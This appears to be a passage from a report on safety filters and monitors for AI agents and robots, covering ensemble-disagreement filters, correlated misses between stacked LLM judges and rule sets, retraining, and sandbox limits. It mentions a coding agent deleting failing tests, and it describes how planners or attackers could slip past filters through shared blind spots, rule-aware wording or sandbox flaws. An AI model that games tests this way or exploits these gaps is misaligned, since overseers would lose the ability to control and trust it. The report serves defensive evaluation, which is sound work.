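*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter for robots that use a world model to predict the results of their actions. A world model may wrongly predict a safe result for an action unlike anything in its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden zone that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

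They trained several small networks to predict the robot's next state. The networks usually agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement measures unfamiliarity. The filter treats high disagreement as a failure and steers the robot away before it gets there. The measure uses the action as well as the predicted state, for much the same reason as Tian and colleagues' round-trip check. In a driving test with a different measure of unfamiliarity, the filter recognised 87% of unsafe positions when the measure used both the action and the predicted state, but only 56% when it used the predicted state alone.

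Seo and colleagues set the limit on disagreement by conformal calibration. They calibrated on familiar actions because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar actions, not misses. In the driving test, raising the limit by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe positions that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

For their main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

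| Filter blocks | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known hazards and unfamiliar actions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Blocking unfamiliar actions cut failures by a third, but the filter overrode five times as many actions and left more runs unfinished. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as unfamiliarity raised overrides to 51% of actions and unfinished runs to 28%, while failures fell only slightly further, to 18%.

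The robot had not trained to get past this filter, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would resist a search for its mistakes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can also be wrong about familiar actions. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, as Bakshi and Bose's five scorers did. A planner that must keep disagreement low can still choose plans that all the networks misjudge in the same way.

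Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied the same idea to a reward model that chooses among answers to school maths problems. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so they reduced each answer's reward by a penalty based on the network's error. With 512 candidate answers, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

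Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model did nearly as well, at 80.3%. This works because typical answers to these problems are usually right. It would work poorly for a coding agent that often deletes failing tests, because deleting them would look typical.

### Combining filters

If two filters each miss 1% of harmful plans and either can block, they jointly miss 0.01% if their errors are independent and 1% if they miss the same plans. (In a two-stage system, by contrast, the second filter can release what the first one caught.) Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the joint miss rate is

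m₁·m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

For two filters with equal miss rates, this gives:

| Correlation | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% | Each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A slight correlation between filters' misses matters more when the filters are better. A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the joint miss rate of two filters that each miss 10% of harmful plans, but multiplies it by about 100 if they each miss 0.1%. In the ten-million-plan example, adding an independent filter with a miss rate of one in 1,000 would cut the chance of a harmful choice from 99.995% to 1%. If the added filter's misses had a correlation of 0.1 with the existing filter's, the chance would be about 64%.

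*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real filters miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a filter should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

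A cruder filter can therefore be the more useful addition. Yang took each possible group of three judges from a panel of four and tried adding either the fourth judge or the rules. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 more actions and the fourth judge caught 22 more, if referrals to a human count as misses. If referrals count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21.

The near-independence didn't hold on a third-party collection where every filter missed most of the dangerous actions. There, the errors of the rules and the judges were about midway between independent and fully shared. Also, nobody was searching for actions that would get past both kinds of filter. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules could word a dangerous action so that it triggers none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

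Using models from different companies seems to help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess true and false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activity, the share was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. For filters with very low miss rates, where the correlation causes nearly all the joint misses, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses by about 28%.

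*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. It also found that more accurate models agree on their mistakes more often. Using more accurate judges may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that the judges share.

More filters also mean more false alarms. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, more than the 60% they had predicted from the separate safeguards.

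### Retraining on found failures

Training examples are most useful when they come from the planner whose plans the filter will check. Labelling the planner's own runs helped Bakshi and Bose's robots more than any other repair, but Bakshi and Bose retrained only once, so the result doesn't show what the planner would have found after many rounds.

Retraining can fix known failures but leave similar ones in place. Yang's rule set gained a rule whenever a test action exposed a gap, and it ended up missing 6.1% of the dangerous actions in that test collection. It missed 52.9% of those in an outside collection covering areas the rules didn't target. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it didn't improve any group of three judges, because the judges already caught everything useful that the new rules caught.

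Khattar and colleagues saw a similar result when they adjusted their score's weights on safety and progress, using decisions in which the robot had 75 candidates to choose from. With gentler selection, the new weights cut violations on one group of tasks from 6 runs in 50 to 2. Across all the tasks held out of the fitting, violations fell only from 5.4% to 4.4% under the same kind of simulator error, and they rose under another kind.

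Many rounds of testing should work better than one, but they will tend to remove the weaknesses that are easiest to find. If each round has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, that weakness has a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds. At 1% per round, its chance of surviving rises to 82%. A planner that searches much harder than the testers may still find a weakness they missed. The testers therefore need to search at least as hard as the planner will, and to measure the miss rate again after each round.

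### Limiting what the agent can do

A fixed limit applies whatever the agent plans. For example, developers can give an agent read-only access to a database or cap its spending. If the limit has no flaw, searching more plans won't help the agent get past it. OpenAI's coding agent runs in a sandbox, which is a limit of this kind. In the sample described earlier, 93% of the agent's actions stayed inside the sandbox, so its reviewer had to judge only the other 7%.

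Fixed limits also help by reducing the harm a bad plan can do if the filter misses it. If a bad plan could do 9,999 times as much harm as a good plan does good, the threshold based on expected harm and benefit is one in 10,000. If hourly backups that the agent can't touch reduce the worst loss to 99 times the benefit, the threshold rises to one in 100. Developers then need about 300 clean trials, instead of 30,000, to support a claim that the risk is that low. Limiting a robot arm's speed also reduces potential harm, because halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

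The drawback of a fixed limit is that it makes no exceptions. An agent with read-only access can't delete even the records that should be deleted, so someone who needs that done will have to do it by hand or relax the limit. A veto is more flexible because it can allow one deletion and block another, but a planner can exploit that flexibility.

Fixed limits can also allow harm, because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read a customer list and upload files could leak the list. Software also enforces these limits, so an agent that is good at finding security flaws may find one in its own sandbox.
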